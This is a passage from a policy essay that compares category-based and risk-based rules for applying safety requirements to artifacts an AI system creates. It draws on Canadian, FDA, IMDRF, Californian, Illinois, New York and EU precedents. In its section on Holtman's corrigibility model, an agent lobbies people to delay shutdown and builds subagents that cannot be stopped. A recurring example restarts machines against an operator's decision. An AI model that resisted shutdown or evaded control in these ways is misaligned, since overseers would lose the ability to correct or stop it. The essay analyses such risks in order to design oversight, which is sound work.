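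Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, whether the directive applies to a system doesn't depend on the technique the system uses. The directive covers a simple program that follows fixed rules if it replaces or assists human judgement, but not one that only performs calculations or applies a clear legal criterion such as a minimum age of 18. It covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that directs clients to government websites, even if both run on the same model.

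A department with a covered system has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The 16 questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and the 20 about impact are worth up to 52. The impact questions cover rights, health, economic interests and the environment, and also how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. The remaining points come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

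The department answers another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, about what it has done to manage the risks. If it earns at least 80 percent of these points, it deducts 15 percent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. The table below lists some of the duties in the April 2023 text of the directive.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Outside reviewers | Who may make the final decision | Approval needed |
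|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | At least one | The system | None |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | At least two | A human | Treasury Board |

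Requirements for staff training and public notice are also stricter at higher levels. Departments must publish the assessment and update it when a system's functions or scope change. Using a system to deliver a different service counts as such a change, but a security patch does not. A category rule includes no similar trigger for reassessment when someone puts an unchanged artifact to a more dangerous use.

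Two features of the scoring would be awkward in a rule for AI-made artifacts. First, a single mitigation point can change a system's level. A system with 95 risk points, or 56 percent, starts at Level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays there, but with 62 it qualifies for the deduction, which lowers its score to 48 percent and moves it to Level II, where no human needs to make the final decision. Second, adding up points can hide an extreme answer. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision but no other points would have 60 out of 169, or 36 percent, and be at Level II. Multiplying likelihood by severity doesn't dilute severity in this way.

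The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. On the risk questions, this makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it. A company that did the same would give its lowest risk ratings to the artifacts it understood least.

The directive as described would cover none of the five artifacts, because none makes or supports an administrative decision. The Secretariat also lists email spam filters among its exclusions. The restart script would be exempt even though it can override an operator. The directive also excludes systems in test environments, but an AI-made artifact can copy itself or damage other systems before anyone puts it to official use. However, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the directive may extend to an AI agent that delegates work, if the agent assists or replaces the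 judgement of human decision makers. Canada's example is more useful for grading artifacts than as a ready-made test for inheritance.

There is little evidence on how the assessment has worked. Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, reported that the directive had won praise in Canada as innovative policy-making. By August 2024 several agencies, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, had used the assessment on their own systems, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). The Secretariat's team had revised the assessment's criteria, requirements and scoring by then but still called it a work in progress.

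*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticizes the questionnaire format, citing a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment includes yes-or-no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", with no room to elaborate, and has little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. None of this evidence shows whether systems with higher scores later caused more harm.

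### Holtman's factory

A mathematical version of the argument does not require a definition of "agent". In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) designs a corrigible agent in a model that makes no categorical distinction between the agent, its subagents, its machines, the people around it and the weather. All are physical processes that change the state of the world. The relevant property of a subagent in this model is what it will do after people press the stop button.

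In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 point for each electric car. When people decide that petrol production should end, they press a button, and from then on the agent loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The agent can also give up some production to lobby people to delay pressing the button, and without any correction it does. Holtman's main correction resembles utility indifference, the design that Soares and colleagues studied. The correction compensates the agent for whatever it loses when people press the button, so it gains nothing by lobbying.

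The agent can then build a second assembly line, run by a subagent that makes only petrol cars. One version of the subagent stops on command and the other cannot process a stop signal. Both cost the same. Holtman simulated four designs:

| Design of the main agent | Second line it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full correction | Either, with no preference | No |
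| Full correction and a penalty | Stoppable | No |
| 90 percent of the correction | Stoppable | A little |

The uncorrected agent builds the stoppable line because it expects to lose points on petrol cars after the button press. The full correction removes both this incentive and the incentive to lobby, so the agent has no preference about which line it builds.

The penalty restores the agent's preference for the stoppable line. It subtracts 10,000 points whenever an agent that adopted the shutdown goal at that moment could expect to earn fewer than 5 points. After the button press, an unstoppable line would lose 20 points in every step by making ten petrol cars, while the main line could earn only 10 points by making electric ones, so the expected total would be negative and the penalty would apply. The stoppable line loses 20 points only in the first step, because the stop signal takes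 one step to arrive. The factory then earns enough to avoid the penalty.

Holtman's other solution is to use only 90 percent of the correction. The agent then still takes some account of what happens after the button press, enough to avoid the unstoppable line. But it also has a weak incentive to delay the press, so it lobbies a little. The version with the penalty does not have this side effect.

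These calculations depend on whether the shutdown goal measures the right thing, not on whether the second line counts as an agent. Holtman shows this with a subagent that builds only petrol engines. The shutdown goal counts finished cars, so the main agent loses nothing if the engine line keeps running for ever, and none of the four designs gives it a reason to make that line stoppable. Designers could add a penalty for every subagent that cannot be stopped, but Holtman points out that this requires definitions of "sub-agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. He assumes instead that advanced agents will usually prefer subagents they can stop and redirect, because they are uncertain what they will need later.

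This gives the company a way to deal with the restart script. If its shutdown goal counted machines that were running after an operator had switched them off, the script would count against the AI system even though it contains no model. A goal that counted only AI models still running would miss the script, just as a list of models and agents does. Holtman's simulated agent predicts everything in its small world perfectly, but a real system would have to estimate what its creations will do.

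### Trust by role

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, similarly bases how much Claude should trust instructions on the sender's role in the conversation, not on whether the sender is a person or another AI. When Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and it should treat what they send back as information to consider, not as instructions, even if they are also copies of Claude.

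This is only an indirect precedent for a risk rule, because roles determine whose instructions a model should follow, while an inheritance requirement sets the safeguards a created artifact must have. A subagent that runs on Claude already has whatever Anthropic's training gave it. The restart script has no role in any conversation, and assigning it one wouldn't make it respect a shutdown.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules can give poor results in situations that their writers didn't foresee. It makes an exception where errors would be very harmful, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. All three conditions could easily apply when an AI system decides whether its own successor is dangerous.

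### When the assessor has an interest in the result

The builder of an artifact often rates it, and a low rating saves the builder work. In Canada, departments assess their own projects and, under government guidance, select their own outside reviewers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists payment for a review among the possible conflicts of interest that reviewers should disclose, yet the directive allows a contracted vendor to serve as the reviewer. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out.

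Defenders of risk rules can reply that a company can measure risk without accepting the builder's opinion. An operator can test the restart script by switching off a machine and waiting a few minutes. Ordinary software can list an artifact's permissions and block it from gaining more. A company can also reverse Canada's treatment of unknown answers and give an artifact the highest rating on any unanswered question, so that the builder has a reason to supply the evidence.

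Category-based rules still leave a builder with a stake in the outcome less to argue about. The case for risk-based rules is strongest when they rely on a few facts that someone else can check, and much weaker when they ask the builder for an overall judgement.

### When harmless parts combine

A rule that rates artifacts one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. For example, an AI system might write a script that copies configuration files, including some passwords, into a private backup folder, and a week later write another that makes that folder searchable by all staff. Each script does what somebody asked for, and a reviewer who saw only one might reasonably give it a low rating, even though together they give everyone in the company access to the passwords.

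Carlucci and colleagues point out that hazards can come from interactions between components even when no component has failed, and that methods that trace accidents to individual failures miss these hazards. They studied a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, where AI agents write and change the company's own code. They found that code review examined each change separately, and that the public documents named nobody responsible for tracking how the overall security policy drifted as changes accumulated.

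The natural response is to assess the whole system. One method for doing this, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, maps who or what controls each process and what information the controller receives. Analysts then look for how an instruction, or the lack of one, could lead to harm. For the two scripts, they would ask who controls access to the backup folder and whether that person learns when its contents change. A company can also limit the combined access of everything an AI system makes during a task, much as OpenAI requires subagents to stay within their parent's scope. The objection doesn't favour categories, because a category rule that exempts scripts does nothing about the passwords.

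Analyzing the whole system makes risk rules more expensive and less exact. It takes skilled people and has to be repeated as the system changes. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly identify different hazards. A company might manage such a review every few months, but not each time its AI system writes a script.

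## Rules that name kinds first and then sort them by risk

A combined rule uses both a list of kinds and a risk assessment, so that the assessment can correct the list where it gives the wrong result. The rule must also specify who has to prove what, and what happens to artifacts that nobody assesses, which could be most of them if an AI system makes hundreds a day.

### Three ways to combine a list with an assessment

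The simplest design is a *screening list*. The company names certain kinds of artifact, and a reviewer assesses every artifact of those kinds to determine which safety requirements it must meet. Canada's directive on automated decisions works roughly like this. The burden of proof falls on the reviewer, because no requirements apply to a listed artifact until someone assesses it, unless the company also forbids such artifacts to run before review.

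A *presumption* reverses the burden by making every artifact of a listed kind meet all the requirements until its builder shows that it is low-risk. For the spam classifier, the builder might show that it produces one number and that the worst it can do is put a message in the wrong folder. If nobody does this, the classifier stays covered, so a busy team will have too many safeguards on harmless models but won't have an unexamined model with no safeguards.

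Under both designs, an artifact of an unlisted kind is exempt however dangerous it is. A *catch-all* addresses this by also covering any unlisted artifact above a stated level of risk. Whoever wants to cover an unlisted artifact has to show that it is above that level, so it stays exempt if nobody checks it. A catch-all would include the restart script, but the company would apply the requirements to it only if something, such as an automatic scan for administrator credentials, brought it to a reviewer's attention.

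A company can use a presumption for listed kinds and a catch-all for the rest. For both, the default matters as much as the test, because the default applies to every case that nobody examines.

### How the FDA sorts medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has classified medical devices by both kind and risk since 1976, when Congress introduced general review of devices before sale. According to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the agency recognises about 1,700 generic types of device, grouped into 16 medical specialties, and assigns each to one of three classes.

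- Class I is for the lowest-risk types. They must meet only the general controls, which are the baseline legal requirements for all devices.
- Class II types must also meet special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries.
- Class III is for the highest-risk types. Their makers normally need premarket approval, for which they must independently demonstrate that the device is safe and effective.

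The FDA mostly assesses risk once for each type of device, and a maker then looks up the type to find its risk class. A clinical mercury thermometer, for example, has its own entry, in Class II. The class also depends on what the maker says the device is for. A scalpel is for cutting tissue, but its label may give a more specialised use, such as making incisions in the cornea.

This sorting greatly reduces the work of reviewing devices before sale. About 74 percent of Class I devices are exempt from notifying the FDA before sale. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, reported that 67 percent of devices entering the market needed no prior review. About a third were compared with earlier devices, a process described below, and only 1 percent went through premarket approval.

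According to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, new types of device, meaning those not on the market before the 1976 law, start in Class III by default, "regardless of the risk they pose". A harmless new device therefore starts in the same class as a new heart valve, and its maker has to get it moved to a lower one.

The usual way out is the *510(k)* route, named after a section of the statute. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and argues that it is *substantially equivalent* to a device already on the market, known as the *predicate*. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, the new device joins the predicate's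 class and must meet the same conditions. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a defence of the system, says 98 percent of reviewed devices take this route.

Congress added *De Novo* review in 1997 for new kinds of devices that have no predicate. At first, a maker had to try the 510(k) route and fail, but since 2012 makers have been able to apply directly. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes what they must submit, including test results, clinical data where relevant, and an explanation of why general or special controls would make the device reasonably safe and effective. The benefits must also be likely to outweigh the risks. The FDA aims to decide within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to send more information.

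If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type with its own controls, and later devices can use the original device as a predicate. If it declines, the device remains in Class III and the maker may not sell it. The FDA can decline because the data are insufficient, so uncertainty counts against the maker. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, an unknown answer lowers the risk score.

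An AI company could add to its list in the same way. The first time its AI system trained a small classifier, the company would assess the classifier fully and record why it was low-risk: it produced one numerical output, had no tools, and could not delete anything. Later classifiers that met this description would need only a quick comparison. However, reviewers could become too lenient about which classifiers count as similar.

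### What happens along the 510(k) chain

Under the 510(k) route, a device inherits its legal status from an older device that it resembles, called a predicate, which may have got its own status the same way. Since 1990, the law has expressly allowed makers to use a predicate that came to market after 1976 and that the FDA cleared only by comparison. These chains of comparison often end at a device that was already on sale in 1976. The FDA's advisory panels sorted those older devices into classes by type, but nobody assessed the safety of each one.

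The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the FDA's 510(k) process generally does not evaluate whether devices are safe and effective. It establishes only that a new device is as safe and effective as its predicate, which doesn't show that the new device is safe unless someone has established that the predicate is. The committee recommended replacing the process once the FDA had gathered enough information to design a better one. It didn't believe there was a public health crisis, and it thought long clinical use gave some confidence in the older devices. But it found the data on devices already in use too poor to support many conclusions about their safety.

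Small differences can also add up. *Predicate creep* is the gradual change that results when makers repeatedly get clearance for devices that differ slightly from their predicates, for example in material or power source. If each generation may be 5 percent more powerful than the one before, the tenth could be about 63 percent more powerful than the original, though no reviewer approved more than a 5 percent step. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports that researchers have named this one cause of the failures of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes.

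*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces one such family. Eleven meshes had each led to more than 100 later devices. Two of them had been on sale before 1976, so the FDA's website had no information about their safety. Six others had no public summary. The summaries of the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no details, and none presented clinical data. The FDA may have had more evidence than it published, but outsiders could not have checked the evidence behind these families of devices.

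The clearest evidence that problems recur along the chain comes from recalls. Class I is the FDA's lowest-risk class for devices but its most serious class for recalls, covering products with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) started with 156 devices that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route and that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They then examined both the earlier devices used to support those clearances and the later devices that relied on the recalled ones.

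The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44 percent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. They also found that 104 of the recalled devices had served as predicates for 265 later ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves as devices from a matched set of predicates (95 percent confidence interval, 3.59 to 11.40).

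Only about a quarter of the predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, so the agency didn't necessarily know in every case that it was approving a copy of a faulty device. A ban on recalled predicates would not have stopped the other clearances. The comparison also doesn't prove that a particular flaw passed from one device to the next, since related devices can fail for other reasons, such as a shared manufacturer or a difficult operation. However, a companion study described by MedTech Dive also found that devices were significantly more likely to be recalled if their predicates had three or more ongoing recalls.

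The risk for any one device is still low. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimated that 0.9 percent of devices cleared through the 510(k) route would have a Class I recall within nine years. Multiplying that by 6.4 gives just under 6 percent, so most devices with a recalled predicate would presumably avoid a Class I recall in that time. The calculation is rough because the two studies covered different devices and periods.

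The same study found that 5.8 percent of devices with premarket approval would have a Class I recall within nine years, despite having gone through the most demanding review. This is probably because the FDA's classes do pick out more dangerous types of device. The low recall rate for 510(k) devices is therefore weak evidence that the comparison works, since most of those devices were less dangerous to begin with.

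In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the FDA defends the process by saying that fewer than 2 percent of 510(k) devices have a Class I or Class II recall each year. It also warns that excessive review of low-risk devices would delay treatment and take staff away from reviewing risky or novel ones. When a type of device proves unsafe, the FDA can move it to Class III and stop makers from using those devices as predicates. It has excluded 1,758 devices since 1976, most of them since 2012.

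The FDA has been slower to restrict makers' choice of predicates. It considered drawing attention to devices that relied on old predicates, but stopped treating age as the main concern after commenters objected, partly because some old implants have a long record of safe use. It then drafted non-binding advice on choosing better predicates, and its guidance agenda lists the final version as under construction.

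Some older devices in Class III, the FDA's highest-risk class, were cleared without the premarket approval that Congress intended for them, because the FDA had not yet assessed their types. Types that were on sale before 1976 could use the 510(k) route until the FDA either required approval or moved them to a lower class. For some types it had done neither by 2009, when it began a programme to decide on those that remained. Between 2003 and 2007, the FDA reviewed 342 Class III submissions through the 510(k) route and cleared 228 of them, according to the systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*.

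An AI company that approves artifacts because they resemble earlier ones could avoid some of this. Its reviewers could compare each new subagent with the last fully assessed one instead of the most recently approved one, which would limit gradual drift from assessed designs. The company could also record which earlier artifact each approval relied on. If the repair subagent turned out to have a dangerous flaw, software could then find and stop everything approved for resembling it within minutes, which regulators can't do with implanted hips.

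### A grid for medical software

In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, proposed a way to sort software that has its own medical purpose and isn't part of a physical device. The method combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the role of the software's output.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
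|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact. Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone or something will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives" management if its output guides the next test or treatment, and only "informs" management if its output does not trigger action in the near term. For example, software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant is in Category IV, software that photographs the lesion to help a doctor decide is in Category III, and software that stores blood pressure readings for a later appointment is in Category I.

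The technique does not affect the category, so a neural network and a simple formula with the same role get the same category. Software for several conditions takes the highest category that applies, and the maker must reconsider the category if the intended use changes. If people without medical training will use the software for a serious condition without professional support, the software is categorized as if the condition were critical.

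The grid is a proposed common vocabulary, not a legal classification. It is also a combined rule, because a program must first count as the right kind of software. It assigns a category to each program separately, even one that is a module in a larger system, so it doesn't solve the problem of two scripts that are harmless alone but expose passwords together.

The grid does not include likelihood. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which supplements the grid, explains that experts have no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of software failure. It suggests assuming that the software will fail, by setting the probability to 1, and estimating the risk from other factors. Carlucci and colleagues found the same difficulty with loss of control over an AI system, and a company could make the same assumption about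 its system's creations.

The 2025 document also recommends choosing a category before taking any safeguards into account. This is stricter than Canada's scoring, in which enough points for mitigation can move a system to a lower level. The document also lists four degrees of autonomy:

- *non-autonomous*, where a person considers the output before acting
- *supervised*, where the software acts without approval but a person can stop it
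- *conditionally autonomous*, where it acts alone only in certain cases
- *autonomous*, where it acts without anyone intervening

The FDA is considering something similar for generative AI. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 that describes a grid with two axes. One is how actively and independently the software operates, from giving general information to taking clinical action on its own. The other is how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. The FDA is taking comments until October 19, so the grid is not yet policy.

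The FDA had moved in the other direction in January, at an earlier stage of the process. *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), an article on the legal news site Mondaq, describes changes to the guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. The agency removed its discussion of two factors, the level of automation and how urgently a doctor must decide, which allows more software to stay outside the definition. If the August grid took effect, it would measure independence only in software that meets the definition, so even a sophisticated risk assessment would not cover the rest.

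### The five artifacts under each rule

To compare the rules directly, suppose that the company considers three versions.

The category rule is the one-sentence rule that covers models and agents but not scripts. The risk rule covers any artifact that can use its present access to undo an operator's decision, start other agents or cause harm that is hard to reverse. The combined rule covers models and agents unless the builder shows that they are low-risk even if somebody copies them or puts them to a new use. As a catch-all, it also covers any other artifact whose permissions allow it to start or stop machines. The last column shows the outcome of the combined rule when nobody assesses the artifact or checks its permissions.

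| Artifact | Category rule | Risk rule | Combined rule | Combined rule, nobody assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming script | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Restart script with administrator credentials | Exempt | Covered | Covered by the catch-all | Exempt |
| Spam classifier | Covered | Exempt | Exempt once the builder shows low risk | Covered |
| Distilled language model | Covered | Exempt for now | Covered | Covered |
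| Repair subagent | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The category rule and the risk rule treat the restart script differently because it is an ordinary script with unusual power. The combined rule covers it because of its credentials, so nobody has to decide whether it is an agent. The requirement would be easy to meet. The script could check for a marker that operators set when they deliberately switch off a machine, and skip that machine without restarting it.

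A category-based rule covers the spam classifier because it is a trained model, while a risk-based rule leaves it out because it can do little harm. Under the combined rule, the builder has to write a short explanation before the classifier is exempt. That is little work for one classifier but a nuisance if the system trains fifty a week, in which case the company should exempt the whole type, as the FDA does with most Class I devices.

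The risk rule treats the distilled model differently from the other two rules. It measures present access, so it exempts the model, which has no tools. The company would have to reassess the model as soon as somebody gave it a command line, but might never find out if that person had taken a copy home. To get an exemption under the combined rule, the builder has to show that the model would remain low-risk after copying, which is hard for a model that will attempt almost any request. If the company followed IMDRF's advice to judge risk before safeguards, keeping the file on a locked server would not qualify the model for an exemption, though it could still be a sensible way to meet the requirements.

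A risk rule that considered future uses could cover the distilled model too. But it would require a forecast for every artifact, including the scripts, while the combined rule requires one only for models and agents.

If nobody assesses anything, the combined rule gives the same results as the category rule. The presumption keeps the classifier covered, and the catch-all never applies to the restart script. A company that adopts a combined rule but doesn't pay for reviewers or scanning software therefore does more paperwork for the same coverage as a category rule. That is still better than a risk rule that covers only what somebody has assessed, which would cover nothing.

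### Whether two tests double the cost

The main objection to combined rules is that they require two tests instead of one, which doubles both the cost and the number of things to argue about. On cost, this is wrong if the alternative is a risk assessment for everything. Suppose the system makes N artifacts, checking one against the list and scanning its permissions costs *c*, a full assessment costs *a*, and a share *s* of the artifacts need one:

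cost of the combined rule = N × c + s × N × a

cost of assessing everything = N × a

Assessing 1,000 artifacts at half an hour each takes 500 hours. If an automatic check takes one second per artifact and 5 percent of the artifacts then need an assessment, the combined rule takes 25 hours of staff time and about 17 minutes of computing. These numbers are invented, but the combined rule would take longer than assessing everything only if nearly every artifact needed an assessment. The objection is much stronger when the alternative is a category rule alone, which would need only the 17 minutes of computing. The company would then spend 25 hours of staff time to exempt the classifier and cover the restart script.

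The worry about disputes is harder to answer. The builder of a borderline artifact can argue first that it isn't an agent and then that it is low-risk anyway. Medical device makers have similar arguments with the FDA, which offers formal rulings, for a fee, on how it would classify a device. The 510(k) process, a comparison that was supposed to be simpler than a full review, now involves an average submission of over 1,000 pages.

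Defenders of combined rules can reply that each argument matters less under them. If a builder persuades a reviewer that a thirty-line script isn't an agent, the catch-all can still apply if the script holds administrator credentials. If the reviewer isn't persuaded, the builder can still get an exemption by showing that the script is harmless. The company can limit disputes over exemptions by basing exemptions on facts that software can check, such as permissions and network access. Keeping the artifact covered until a dispute is over also removes the builder's reason to prolong it, though a builder with a good case may have to wait.

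## How AI laws decide when a derived model carries duties

Lawmakers have already had to choose criteria for one kind of created artifact, a model made from another model. A company can fine-tune a powerful model for a new purpose or distill it into a smaller one, and the result may keep much of the original's ability. If safety duties applied only to the original, a developer could avoid them by releasing a slightly altered copy. But extending them to every altered copy would give a small firm that adapted a model to handle its own paperwork the same duties as a leading AI company.

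The laws that address derived models combine category-based and risk-based criteria. They cover only AI models, mostly general-purpose ones, and use training compute to decide which of those carry duties. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. The laws differ in how they count the compute used to modify an existing model and in who is responsible for the result.

### Copies and fine-tunes under SB 1047

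The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had the broadest provisions on derived models. It defined a *covered model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at more than a stated cost. Its *covered model derivatives* included unmodified copies, copies changed after training by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They also included copies combined with other software, according to Inside Global Tech.

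California's proposed SB 1047 used a fine-tuning threshold to decide who was responsible for a derived model. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, produced a new covered model, according to JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*. The company that fine-tuned it became a developer with its own duties. A company that used less compute did not become a developer, and its fine-tuned copy remained a derivative of the original, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2024). Developers could not make a covered model or a derivative available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin’* (2024).

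An earlier draft of SB 1047 had no such limit, so a model counted as a derivative however much further training it had received, unless somebody had trained it entirely independently. The original developer could therefore have been responsible for a model that another company had mostly rebuilt. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the amendment that added a limit "The Big Fix". At that stage the limit was a 25 percent share rather than a fixed number of operations.

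Early versions also tried to judge a model by what others could make from it. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a model had a "hazardous capability" even if the capability would appear only after fine-tuning. This rule applies a risk-based test to derived models before anyone has made them. It puts the duty on the company best able to test the original model, but that company has to predict what others will do with it.

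### Adding up the compute in California and Illinois

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It mainly requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its threshold is also 10²⁶ FLOP, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and modifications. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. For example, if a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold.

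The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in 2026, counts compute in the same way. The total includes the compute used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

The outcome is less clear when a different company does the fine-tuning. Suppose a company uses 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune another company's model, which took slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The resulting model is over the threshold, but the second company supplied only about 1 percent of the compute. Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". That could mean all the compute used to train the model or only the compute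 the second company used.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in the Senate in May, dealt with part of the problem. The original trainer would not have counted as the frontier developer of a version modified by an unaffiliated person. The modifier would have counted if they met the definition for that version. The clause didn't specify whether the compute used to train the original model counted towards the modifier's total, and the Act as passed omits it.

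Illinois has a second test that does not depend on compute. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The test could cover a change that uses little compute but has serious effects, but developers set the criteria themselves and have less work to do if few changes meet them.

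### New York's lost distillation clause

Adding up fine-tuning compute does little to cover distillation, because the smaller model's compute is usually counted separately. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally had a separate clause for distilled models. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, it covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. A distilled model could therefore carry duties because of its origin, even if its own training used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

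Amendments removed the distillation clause before the law's effective date of January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed both the clause and the cost threshold, and brought the definition of a frontier model into line with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports that the final law leaves out distilled models.

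### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, who is usually whoever develops the model and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore propose a test. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats this as the likely result when

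compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

The modifier may not know how much compute the original took and may be unable to estimate it. In that case the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold:

- If the original is a model "with systemic risk", a class presumed to include every general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
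- For any other general-purpose model, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The substitute limit can be much stricter than the real one. If the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that knows the original figure can fine-tune the model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming a provider, but a company that cannot find it out would exceed the substitute limit with the same amount of compute. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for the figure, though the original provider may not disclose it.

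The Commission chose a share of the original compute because the same modification costs more on a larger model. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Fine-tuning all of an existing model leaves P unchanged, so the comparison reduces to the amount of data:

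(6 × P × D of the modification) ÷ (6 × P × D of the original) = D of the modification ÷ D of the original

The test then depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer. One of the Commission's sample models has about 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need more than 6 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it mainly forward-looking.

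A modifier who becomes a provider usually has to document only the changes and the new training data, not the whole model. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

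The original provider's duties continue when it modifies its own model, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final guidelines, notes that the final version applies the one-third test explicitly to outside companies only.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. There is no clear sign that it has revised the one-third test. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models but describes no change to the test.

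### Why lawmakers use compute

The Commission says it could not realistically list every capability that makes a model general-purpose, and that many companies need a condition they can check easily. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate reasonably well. Because developers have to reserve computing power before training begins, they can usually tell by then whether a model will pass the threshold, whereas they can test its capabilities only once there is a model to test.

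The second reason is the burden on smaller firms. A European Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses modify existing models, and that a small modification should not bring all the duties of a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that those who modify models become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

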